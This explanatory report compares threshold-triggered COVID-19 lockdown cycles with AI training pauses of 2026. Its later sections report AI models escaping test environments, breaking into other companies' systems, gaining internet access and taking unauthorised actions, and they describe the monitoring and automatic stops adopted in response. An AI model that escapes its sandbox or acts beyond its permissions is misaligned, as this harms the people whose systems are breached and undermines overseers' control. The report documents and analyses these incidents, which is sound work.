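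Detection may not work as these equations assume. De Martino and Caccioli's fit to the first wave in Lombardy and the Basque Country had an average error of about 20 percent, which they considered good enough for a qualitative description. They attributed the error to the model's simplicity, especially its constant detection rate. Their estimate for Lombardy also implies that people took about a month to recover, probably because the region's tests mostly found the critically ill.

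### Delay in carrying out a decision

Lockdowns also take time to carry out, which te Vrugt and colleagues modeled as a gradual change in the transmission rate. *Feedback control of the COVID-19 pandemic with guaranteed non-exceeding ICU capacity* (2020) similarly assumes that people take time to respond when the government switches its distancing policy fully on or off.

A gradual change of this kind has nearly the same effect on the cycle as a fixed delay. If the transmission rate approaches its new value at rate α, the gradual start adds (g + d)/α to the logarithmic height, as much as a delay of 1/α would. For te Vrugt and colleagues' α of 0.206 per day, that delay is 4.9 days. Once the change is complete, infections follow the same path as if the whole lockdown had taken effect 4.9 days late. The delays in reporting, deciding and carrying out the decision can therefore be added together.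 Adding five days to the 14 in the running example would lengthen the wave from 160 days to about 182.

The peak depends more on the details. With the German rates and a low threshold, infections would keep rising for 14 days after the start of a shutdown and peak at about four times the threshold, even if the authority knew the exact number infected. The rise lasts this long because the shutdown brings the reproduction number down to only 0.84, so nearly the whole reduction in contact has to happen before infections stop growing.

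In te Vrugt and colleagues' simulations, the highest peak depended only on the threshold for starting a shutdown, not on the threshold for ending it. The delay formula gives the same result, since the peak of I2 × e^(gτ) doesn't contain I1. An authority that mainly wants to protect its hospitals should therefore set the upper threshold well below their capacity. In the running example, with 14-day-old figures, it would have to act when infections were at less than a seventh of the level hospitals could handle.

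### How much delay can a graded response tolerate?

An on-off rule cycles however short the delay is. If the authority can tighten and loosen restrictions by degrees, infections may settle at a steady level, but only if the figures are recent enough. Two analyses disagree widely on how recent the figures must be.

Casella considered an authority that adjusts restrictions continuously to keep infections on a planned path. He required the control to keep working even if the authority was somewhat wrong about how much its measures reduce transmission. Using a standard result on the limits of linear control, he found that the total delay must be less than 0.225 times the outbreak's doubling time. In the running example, the limit is 1.1 days. With the doubling times he estimated for the weeks just before the full lockdowns, the limit is 1.0 to 1.3 days. The actual delay was 11 to 16 days.

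Casella concluded that this kind of control is feasible only when the reproduction number is below about 1.1, because infections then double slowly enough for the reports to keep up. Halving the delay would raise the limit to about 1.2. He acknowledged that these limits have not been proved for every possible feedback policy.

The limit that Galante and colleagues derived is about 20 times more generous. In their rule, the strictness of restrictions is proportional to the number of new infections there would have been without any restrictions, based on figures that are τ days old. Near the steady level, a small deviation x then follows

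dx/dt = −γ × x(t − τ),

so the authority is always correcting the deviation of τ days ago. If τ is below π/(2γ), or 1.57 infectious periods, the oscillations die out. Above that, they grow. (The theorem as printed has π/2 multiplied by γ, but the proof gives π/(2γ).) The limit is 22 days for an infectious period of two weeks. For the eight-day period in Galante and colleagues' own simulations it is 12.6 days, which falls inside Casella's range of actual delays. At the limit, each oscillation lasts exactly four times the delay, the same as the shortest possible cycle under a single threshold.

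The two limits differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what the authority knows. To work out how many infections there would have been without restrictions, it needs to know how much the restrictions reduce transmission. If it knows this exactly, the growth rate of the epidemic drops out of the equation. Governments in 2020 did not have this knowledge. An early study that Casella cites gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 80 percent for how much a lockdown reduces the reproduction number. Galante and colleagues' limit also applies only to small deviations from the steady level. It is best read as an upper bound on the tolerable delay, and a real authority would need to be much faster.

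Averaging the figures to remove noise reduces how much fixed delay is tolerable. When Galante and colleagues combined a fixed delay with an exponentially weighted average of past figures, the longest tolerable fixed delay fell from 1.57 infectious periods towards 1 as the averaging window grew.

Stability also depends on which count the rule uses. With no reporting delay, a graded rule based on the number of people in hospital was always stable near its steady level. A rule based on intensive care could be unstable if restrictions tightened too steeply as the beds filled, because patients pass through a hospital ward first, so the intensive care count lags further behind infections.

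A delay does much less damage when the response is mild. *A feedback SIR (fSIR) model highlights advantages and limitations* (2020) simulates people who reduce their contacts smoothly as infections rise, which lowers the epidemic's peak by about 30 percent. A delay of up to seven days raised that lower peak by less than 10 percent, and a 14-day delay raised it by 25 percent, which still left it about 12 percent below the peak with no response. These increases are far smaller than the sevenfold overshoot in the running example because the simulated epidemic is so large that it peaks mostly by running out of people to infect.

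An authority can also try to estimate the current count from its old figures. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (Molnár, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to compensate for incubation and testing delays. In the running example, the authority would multiply its 14-day-old count by e^(gτ), or 7.4, and compare the result with the threshold. There would be no overshoot if its estimate of the growth rate were exactly right, but infections would peak at about 1.5 times the threshold if the estimate were 20 percent too low.

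## Did real lockdowns cycle because of their thresholds?

Thresholds probably explain only a small part of why infections came in waves during the pandemic and governments repeatedly lifted and reimposed restrictions. New variants, the seasons and people's own caution also affected infections, and governments often changed their rules before completing two cycles.

Modellers expected an on-off pattern from the start. A week before Britain's first lockdown, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated a rule based on new COVID-19 cases in intensive care. Schools and universities would close and the whole population would reduce its contacts when there were more than 100 such cases in a week, and these measures would end when the number fell below 50. People with symptoms would isolate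 throughout, and their households would quarantine.

With an R0 of 2.2, the measures were in force for about two thirds of the time. That share rose with R0, from 61 percent at an R0 of 2 to 84 percent at 2.6. Changing the lower threshold did not affect that share or the peak demand for intensive care beds, but lowering it reduced deaths. The simulation followed individual people through homes, schools and workplaces, so it is a useful check on the simpler formulas, and its results largely agree with them.

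The overshoot was also large. At an R0 of 2.2, about 1,600 patients would be in intensive care at the peak. With an average stay of ten days, reaching that peak would take at least 1,100 admissions a week, or 11 times the upper threshold. Ferguson and colleagues expected new measures to take two to three weeks to affect hospital figures. That is long enough for an overshoot of this size if infections double every four to six days.

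### The fits to Lombardy and the Basque Country

De Martino and Caccioli fitted their model that includes undetected cases to daily reports from two regions. The data began on 1 March 2020 and ran until early June for the Basque Country and early August for Lombardy.

| | Basque Country | Lombardy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.9 ± 0.1 | 5.2 ± 0.2 |
| Transmission during lockdown, as a share of normal | 1.3% ± 0.4 | 4% ± 1 |
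| Average time to recover | About two weeks | About a month |

They called Lombardy's R0 anomalously high and attributed it to the slow recovery rate, since a longer infectious period raises R0. If people in Lombardy were infectious for two weeks instead, and infections grew and shrank at the fitted rates, R0 would be about 3, close to the Basque figure.

The same change would raise estimated transmission during the lockdown from a twenty-fifth of normal to about a fifth. The small error margins in the table understate the uncertainty because they don't allow for a mistaken recovery rate.

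The Basque lockdown also looks implausibly effective. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that about a third of transmission happens within households, and a lockdown doesn't stop people from infecting those they live with. A fall to 1.3 percent of normal would require nearly all household transmission to stop too.

The fits cover only the first wave, so even with better estimates they couldn't show that lockdowns cause repeated waves. De Martino and Caccioli also rejected any set of parameters that didn't produce at least one lockdown. This was reasonable, since both regions did lock down, but it means they never tested the threshold rule against an epidemic that turned around for some other reason.

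They plotted new cases against active cases and got a loop, which would be a limit cycle in the SIS version of the model. But any single outbreak produces a similar loop, because active cases peak later than new ones. The model's average error of about 20 percent shows only that it describes one rise and fall reasonably well. By the time they published, the second wave looked smoother in some regions, with the reproduction number staying near 1, which they attributed to partial restrictions and selective closures.

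### One full cycle in Illinois

Illinois came closer to the model. In July 2020 it published a plan for its 11 health regions, based on the share of COVID-19 tests that came back positive. If a region's seven-day average was at least 8 percent for three days in a row, the state would close indoor dining and bars and limit gatherings to 25 people. If the average was 6.5 percent or less for three days, these restrictions would end.

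Region 7, south of Chicago, went through a full cycle in 58 days, with restrictions in force for 23 of them. The restrictions began on 26 August and ended on 18 September, when the rate was down to 5.6 percent, according to *State Public Health Officials Announce Region 7 to Return to Phase 4* (Illinois Department of Public Health, 2020). A month later the region's rate passed 8 percent again, and restrictions returned on 23 October, according to *State Public Health Officials Announce COVID-19 Resurgence Mitigations* (Illinois Department of Public Health, 2020).

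Region 2 followed a similar path before it had any regional restrictions to lift, so lifting restrictions may not explain this pattern, even though it resembles a thermostat's cycling. The Region 2 figures come from the Illinois Department of Public Health (2020).

| | Region 7 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late August to early September | Above 8%, restrictions begin | 7.7%, no regional restrictions |
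| Mid-September to early October | 5.6%, restrictions end | 5% |
| Late October | Above 8%, restrictions return | 7.2% |
| Early November | Still above 8% and rising | 9.3%, restrictions begin |

Region 2 is an imperfect control because it bottomed out later than Region 7 and may have been affected by restrictions elsewhere in the state. Still, its rise in October can't have been a rebound from lifting its own restrictions. Something common to both regions could have caused much of Region 7's second wave, and Governor JB Pritzker pointed to colder weather and infections spreading from neighbouring states.

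After more than 14 days under these restrictions, the rates in Region 7 and two other regions were still above 8 percent and rising, so the state tightened the restrictions there on 11 November (*State Public Health Officials Announce Additional COVID-19 Resurgence Mitigations*, Illinois Department of Public Health, 2020). The rule couldn't complete a second cycle without the rate falling below the lower threshold.

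By 20 November all 11 regions were in a third, stricter tier, and the state had changed the conditions for leaving it. Shaw Local's *Here's where each health region in northern Illinois stands* (2020) reported that a region now needed a rate below 12 percent for three days, enough free hospital and intensive care beds, and falling hospitalizations. A region could therefore leave the strictest tier at a rate that would have triggered restrictions in August. The formulas for the length of a wave don't apply when the thresholds change partway through it.

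### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's federal "emergency brake" of April 2021 used the same threshold to impose and lift restrictions, with waiting periods. The restrictions included a night curfew, the closure of many shops and limits on private meetings. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* (2021), they applied two days after a district had spent three days in a row above 100 new infections per 100,000 people per week, and ended two days after five working days in a row below 100. Schools had to close above 165.

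If infections took two weeks to affect the restrictions, a one-threshold cycle would last at least 56 days, four times the delay. The rule was in force for at most 68 days, from 24 April to 30 June, so there was barely time for one cycle.

It also began almost everywhere at once. The news site The Local reported that about 351 districts and cities were above 100 just before the brake took effect. State leaders had agreed on a similar brake in March, but many states departed from it, according to The Local, so we can't tell from a published threshold what a government did.

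Infections fell steeply after the federal rule took effect. Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, concluded that the rule contributed significantly to the fall. They compared growth rates in the 16 states before Easter, from Easter to 24 April, and from 24 April to 14 May. In the middle period, infections grew more slowly in states with stricter contact rules. This difference disappeared once the federal rule applied everywhere. Hamburg, which already had a curfew, showed no significant change when the federal rule began.

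They also considered whether vaccination or spring weather explained the fall in infections. Few people aged 15 to 59 had been vaccinated, but infections fell significantly in that group too. April and May were unusually cold and wet, so they doubted that the weather was responsible.

Statisticians in Munich were more sceptical. Berger, Gauß and colleagues (2021), in *CODAG Bericht Nr. 16*, looked for dates when the trend in Germany's reproduction number changed. The number had started falling in mid-April, before the brake, and had also been falling before the partial lockdown of 2 November 2020 and the tightening of 16 December. They found no direct connection between the reproduction number and the measures since September 2020, though they accepted that the brake might have helped.

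The timing supports the sceptics' view of what started the decline. Casella found a lag of 9 to 12 days in case reports. With that lag, about half of Schuppert and colleagues' final period reflects infections from before the brake.

Intensive care admissions, which depend less on testing, support the same conclusion. With a lag of two to three weeks, the brake should have affected them between about 8 and 15 May. Berger and colleagues listed the latest change in trend for 13 states or groups of states, and 12 of these changes came before 8 May. The brake may have kept infections falling, but it probably didn't start the decline. The differences between states suggest that earlier state rules could have contributed.

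### Austin's alert stages

Austin, Texas, used four alert stages based on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. Yang, Sürer and colleagues, who helped design the system, modeled it in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021). In their model, the city tightened and relaxed restrictions at the same thresholds but had to stay in each stage for at least two weeks. The strictest stage, red, began above 120 admissions a day.

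That threshold didn't last either. In October 2020, hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200, and Austin lowered its thresholds for the two strictest stages. The city moved to red on 23 December. The number of intensive care patients peaked just below the new capacity 20 days later, which fits the lag that Ferguson and colleagues expected. Austin left red on 9 February 2021 and relaxed again on 13 March.

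This is good evidence that a threshold rule can limit a wave, though it doesn't show that the rule caused the wave. The summer 2020 surge is a better candidate for a rebound. Yang and colleagues described a stay-home order, then a reopening that led to the surge, then new restrictions and mask requirements that reduced transmission. But the city was also following the state's reopening orders, so its own thresholds didn't fully control when restrictions ended.

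### Variants, seasons and people's own behaviour

A new variant can push infections over a threshold without anyone lifting restrictions. Schuppert and colleagues linked Germany's third wave, in spring 2021, to the more infectious Alpha variant, and the wave grew even though all the states had some limits on private contact. By July, Küchenhoff, Antes and colleagues (2021) were analysing the next variant, Delta, in *CODAG Bericht Nr. 18*. In December, Weigert, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2021) discussed a fourth wave, then under way, in *CODAG Bericht Nr. 24*. The federal brake had expired months earlier, on a date set in advance, so its threshold can't have determined when that wave began.

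Seasons are a plausible cause of the autumn waves in 2020. Germany's reproduction number began to rise in late September, and the share of positive tests in Illinois rose during October. The two places had different rules and were far apart, so the similar timing suggests a common cause. That cause could be the weather or people returning to school and work after the summer.

Voluntary caution makes the effect of official restrictions harder to measure. If people avoid each other when they hear that cases are rising, infections may start falling before the government acts. This is one possible reason the German reproduction number fell before new measures. People's reactions can also produce waves without any official threshold if the news reaches them late.

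People may also tire of staying apart, which researchers call distancing fatigue. Carnehl, Fukuda and Kos (2023), in *Time-varying Cost of Distancing*, tested whether this could explain second waves by adding it to an SIR model. In their model, each susceptible person chooses a level of exposure to others,

1 − βηI/c,

where η is the cost of catching the disease and c is the cost of keeping away from people. Exposure can't go below zero. People are more careful when infections (I) are high, and less careful when distancing costs more. Fatigue raises c according to how much a person has distanced recently.

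Fatigue alone provably can't cause a second wave in this model. As infections fall, people distance less, so fatigue builds up more slowly and eventually fades. It never raises exposure fast enough for infections to start growing again. Lifting a lockdown differs from fatigue because it makes distancing more burdensome all at once.

Fatigue can make that rebound worse, because people who are tired of distancing take fewer precautions after a lockdown than they otherwise would. In one simulation, a strict early lockdown led to more total infections than no lockdown. The model also implies that waiting for very low infections before easing a lockdown has a drawback, because people then have less reason to be careful. If most people are still susceptible, even a modest relaxation can start a new wave.

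The proof assumes permanent immunity and a virus that doesn't change, so fatigue could still have contributed to real waves. Goldstein, Yeyati and Sartorio, cited by Carnehl and colleagues, found that restrictions did significantly less to reduce deaths after four months of lockdown. Fatigue of this kind could stop a lockdown from reducing infections.

These causes are hard to separate statistically. *StopptCOVID Studie Daten Analyse und Ergebnisse*, a German study, related the reproduction number to official measures while adjusting for vaccination, variants, seasons and school holidays. But governments often tightened or relaxed several measures at about the same time, so for some measures the study could estimate only a combined effect. It also estimated how restrictions affected transmission, not whether thresholds made the waves recur.

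The evidence that lifting restrictions can bring infections back is stronger than the evidence that thresholds produced a cycle. Ferguson and colleagues noted that transmission rebounded in American cities when they lifted controls during the 1918 influenza pandemic. Li, Bertozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal policy for control of epidemics with constrained time intervals*, produced a second wave in a model by relaxing restrictions on a fixed timetable rather than at a threshold. So a rebound after reopening does not by itself show that a threshold rule caused it.

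Region 7 is the clearest case of a threshold rule switching restrictions on, off and on again, but comparison with Region 2 suggests that much of Region 7's second wave would have happened anyway. The threshold explanation fits Germany's third and fourth waves poorly, and Austin's summer surge looks more like a rebound from reopening than a cycle set by the city's thresholds. In these places, thresholds had more effect on when restrictions began and ended than on whether infections returned.

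## How have AI pauses been started and ended?

Most of the AI pauses of 2026 began after a serious incident and ended when a company decided its safeguards had improved. Nobody started a pause when the number of incidents rose above one threshold and ended it when the number fell below another, as Illinois did with restrictions based on the share of positive COVID-19 tests. But OpenAI has paused training more than once, and the driverless taxi company Waymo has suspended the same service twice, so either could be at the start of a cycle.

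Researchers had proposed more systematic rules three years earlier.

### Two proposals from 2023

Two papers dated 30 September 2023 described how developers could stop building or using a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, dealt mainly with models in development. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
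2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold.

A pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use.

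Alaga and Schuett suggested making it harder to end a pause than to avoid one. A model that had failed might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests before work on it could resume. This is a threshold gap, but pausing alone would not enable the model to pass. Its developer would have to retrain it or build better controls around it.

They didn't propose any numbers for the pause threshold. They wanted it to be very high, because pausing is so disruptive, but they also wanted it to catch every model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They left open how to balance the two. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that AI labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

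The third step could make pauses much more frequent. If five developers each had a model fail once every ten months, and each failure stopped all five, the industry would pause every two months on average. Limiting each pause to similar models would lower that rate, but Alaga and Schuett didn't define "similar". They also noted that a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

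Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of the scheme, which differ in who ends the pause. If the scheme is voluntary, each developer ends its own pause. If it rests on a contract between developers, they end the pause together. The other two versions leave the decision to a shared auditor or, where the scheme rests on the law, a regulator. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was particularly promising and the voluntary version was the worst. The companies that paused training in 2026 followed the voluntary version, since each decided for itself when to stop and restart.

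The other paper was about models already in use. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argued that a company should be able to choose from five kinds of restriction:

- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering outputs
- forbidding particular uses
- shutting the model down

One process for restricting an AI model has four parts. The company first prepares, which includes deciding what will trigger a restriction and arranging fallback systems for customers who depend on the model. It then monitors the model, restricts it if a trigger is met, and finally repairs it and restores service.

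In one scenario, a company raises its limit on hourly prompts, and some users exploit the change to run cyberattacks and a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It removes the restored limit several months later because it has identified the attackers and added more restrictions and tracking. A fall in the number of attacks wouldn't have been enough for the company to remove it.

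O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to be reluctant to use these measures. Withdrawing a model costs money, damages the company's reputation, and may help a less careful competitor. The measures are also largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls access.

### What company policies and laws now provide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets a threshold for a pause. If a model reaches the framework's Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The condition is weak if read literally, because a company can specify a safeguard before it works.

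OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced Astra, the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It defined a Critical model as one that, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The threshold is a description, so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. Fortune reported that some safety experts thought this might mean OpenAI had already passed its own limit. OpenAI did not rate the models involved as Critical. When it gave Astra that rating in September, it said no earlier model had reached that level.

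The threshold may also change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Illinois and Austin also changed their lockdown thresholds once the pandemic had tested them.

OpenAI has separate rules for stopping individual jobs quickly. Under a procedure announced in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

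Newer rules at OpenAI remove some human judgement. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A further mechanism for research jobs halts the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These rules come from *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI policy of 18 November that also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release.

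Automatic stops are the part of OpenAI's policies most like a thermostat, because a reading triggers them without anyone's approval. They are also far quicker than the lockdowns of 2020, but the time is counted only from when monitoring detects something. The only numbers in these rules are times, not levels of harm.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, a decision that critics raised again in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic still paused some of its training later that year.

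The law mainly requires AI developers to plan for risks rather than pause deployment. The Preparedness Framework is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a broadly similar policy. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Neither law has an automatic trigger like the one in Germany's emergency brake.

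OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with both laws. Its risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, so a pause in training an unreleased model would mostly fall outside the framework.

In one policy statement, OpenAI calls for international agreement on compatible approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI says it would support these approaches even if they slowed progress in AI capabilities.

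### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this was a restriction on particular users, but it became a shutdown when Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Access partly returned on 26 June, after 14 days, and began to return more widely on 1 July, after 19 days.

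The order was based on customers' nationality, which doesn't rise and fall as a case count does, and not on the number of incidents. The pause could therefore end only when Anthropic found a way to comply or the government changed its position.

The order did not lead to a general policy of stopping AI. In September, President Trump told reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). Without a published rule, nobody can calculate when the next order might come.

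### When did OpenAI first pause?

Condon dated OpenAI's first halt to July, but other reports date it to August, when the company announced it. OpenAI's statement of 18 August explains most of the difference, because it describes two separate stops.

The first pause came immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools that might have internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which jobs could safely restart.

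The other stop was the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave no start date, but described the pause in the past tense in its announcement on 18 August. If the pause lasted a full two weeks, it began no later than 4 August. The first stop was in July, and the second may have begun that month too.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. It reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause had already started by then, so that conclusion can't have triggered it.

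The Hugging Face incident is the more likely trigger, although early test results on Astra could have contributed. OpenAI played down the connection, telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

OpenAI spent the two weeks strengthening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring. It then restarted only part of the work, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

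### Astra and the one written threshold

The slowdown on Astra is the only case in this record that followed a threshold written down beforehand. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release.

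OpenAI acted on an unconfirmed reading, and needed another 25 days of tests to conclude that Astra met the threshold. Acting early makes sense for this kind of danger, and it avoids some of the overshoot that comes from waiting for complete data.

The halt was partial. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under OpenAI's strictest security requirements. Many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, with priority given to safety research.

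A capability threshold started the slowdown, but the reading never came back down. If anything, it rose between August and September as the evidence of Astra's capabilities grew stronger, so only new safeguards could end the slowdown. Despite the reading, OpenAI released a version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

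### Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it didn't need one because its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Less than two weeks later, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had paused too, temporarily halting reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet from testing environments. Nolan (2026) also reported the halt in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

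Anthropic's pause applied to high-risk reinforcement learning and lasted several weeks, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic also introduced a classifier, a program that blocks suspicious actions as they happen and hands control to a person.

These two pauses did not follow Alaga and Schuett's scheme, under whose third step Anthropic would have paused similar work after a failure at OpenAI. Instead, Anthropic first argued that its own models were different, then stopped because of its own incidents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating this kind of pacing across labs and countries.

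### OpenAI's second training pause

OpenAI's next pause, after an internal research model gained limited internet access, ran from 20 September to 1 October.

Early news reports gave a different cause and start date for the pause. On 26 September, Condon linked it to a disclosure, made the day before, that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Condon wrote that the decision to halt came hours after that disclosure. OpenAI later said that the internet access had caused the pause, which was already five days old at the time of the disclosure.

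Another report, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the internet access to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI took 18 days to respond. The date is more likely a typo for 20 September, the day the pause began.

OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company judges for itself whether it has met this condition, which includes no test that an outsider could check. Training restarted after 11 days with tighter security and no internet access for the most advanced models. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, about three weeks after the restart.

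The day before that announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This shows that OpenAI could meet its own condition while its system still had flaws that outsiders could find. It doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, because the company was deliberately looking for such flaws, and cutting off the internet should limit the harm that any one of them can cause. A shared auditor of the kind Alaga and Schuett preferred could have looked for these flaws before the restart.

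OpenAI said it would have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other issues emerge, Condon reported. That implies repeated pauses, but they would differ from a thermostat's cycle because new problems in more capable models would cause them.

### Waymo's two freeway suspensions

Waymo's pauses stopped one use of its driverless cars while others continued. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A week later, its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets.

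A rule that counted injuries would not have triggered this suspension. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The company also found that, across more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California acted because the cars' behavior suggested that they could cause serious harm in a situation they didn't handle properly.

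Waymo can decide for itself when to return to freeways in other states, but in California the state must first lift its ban.

### A delay that no incident prompted

Anthropic announced three measures on 30 November. It would delay pretraining until at least January to improve security and alignment. It would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

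The 14-day wait is the simplest of the three because it ends after a set time. The pretraining delay is also partly timed. It has a minimum length and a purpose, but no published test that Anthropic must pass in January.

The hold on releases lasts until the filters are better, which is a real condition for resuming. Whether the hold has a clear end depends on how much better the filters have to be. Of the three, only this hold directly affects customers.

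### What started and ended each pause

The table lists the pauses in the order in which they began or became public. Waymo's first suspension appears together with its second.

| Pause | What started it | Length | What had to change before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline, 12 June | US government order | 14 days to partial return, 19 to the start of wider restoration | Anthropic's ability to comply, or the order itself |
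| OpenAI's research jobs with code or internet tools, July | Hugging Face incident | Different for each job | Security controls for each job |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, by 4 August | Probably the same incident | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Slower development of Astra, 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Different for each job | Safeguards fit for a Critical model |
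| Anthropic's high-risk reinforcement learning, reported 1 September | Unauthorised actions by agents | Several weeks | Safeguards, including real-time blocking |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation, 20 September | Research model gained internet access | 11 days | Additional safeguards and no internet access |
| Waymo's freeway rides, second suspension in November | Cars entered a construction closure | At least a week | In California, the state's ban |
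| Anthropic's pretraining, announced 30 November | No incident | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic's general releases, announced 30 November | No incident | Open-ended | Filters against misuse |

No numerical threshold triggered any of these pauses. Astra's slowdown came closest, but the Critical level describes what a model can do, and people have to judge whether a model has reached it.

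The lack of numbers has a practical reason. A model breaking into another company's systems is serious enough that a developer would want to pause after the first incident. A count is then of little use for ending the pause, because the only lower number is zero, and the count reaches zero as soon as the system stops running. Developers therefore need other evidence that restarting is safe, and in 2026 that evidence was mostly a list of improvements they had made.

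OpenAI resumed training under changed conditions, with new monitoring after the first pause and no internet access after the second. Anthropic also added a safeguard around its September pause. The June order is harder to classify, because access could have returned if the order or the rules on who could log in changed, even if the models did not.

### Does any pair of pauses amount to a cycle?

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice, each time after a model had got beyond its intended limits, and the second incident came after the work had restarted. This is the most obvious candidate for a cycle like that of lockdowns. If it were one full cycle, it would have lasted at least 47 days from the start of the first pause to the start of the second, with training on hold for at most 30 percent of that time.

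But chance could also produce a second incident so soon. If incidents serious enough to stop training happened at random, on average once every two months of training and regardless of earlier pauses, the probability of another within 33 days (the time from 18 August to 20 September) would be about 42 percent. The two-month average is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that one short interval between pauses is weak evidence of a cycle.

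A self-sustained cycle also requires the system to return to roughly the same condition each time. OpenAI restarted with stronger security and its models continued to improve, so the second incident happened in a different research environment, possibly with a more capable model. An ordinary cycle also has a period of full activity between pauses, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, so some of the first pause may have continued into the second.

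Waymo's two suspensions resemble a lockdown more closely, because stopping and restarting the service directly affects the number of freeway incidents. But it is unclear whether the hazard rose after the first suspension ended. It may have been constant, with the cars running into trouble whenever they met a situation they couldn't handle. Road closures happen for reasons unrelated to Waymo's pauses, so the November suspension looks more like the result of an outside event than part of a cycle.

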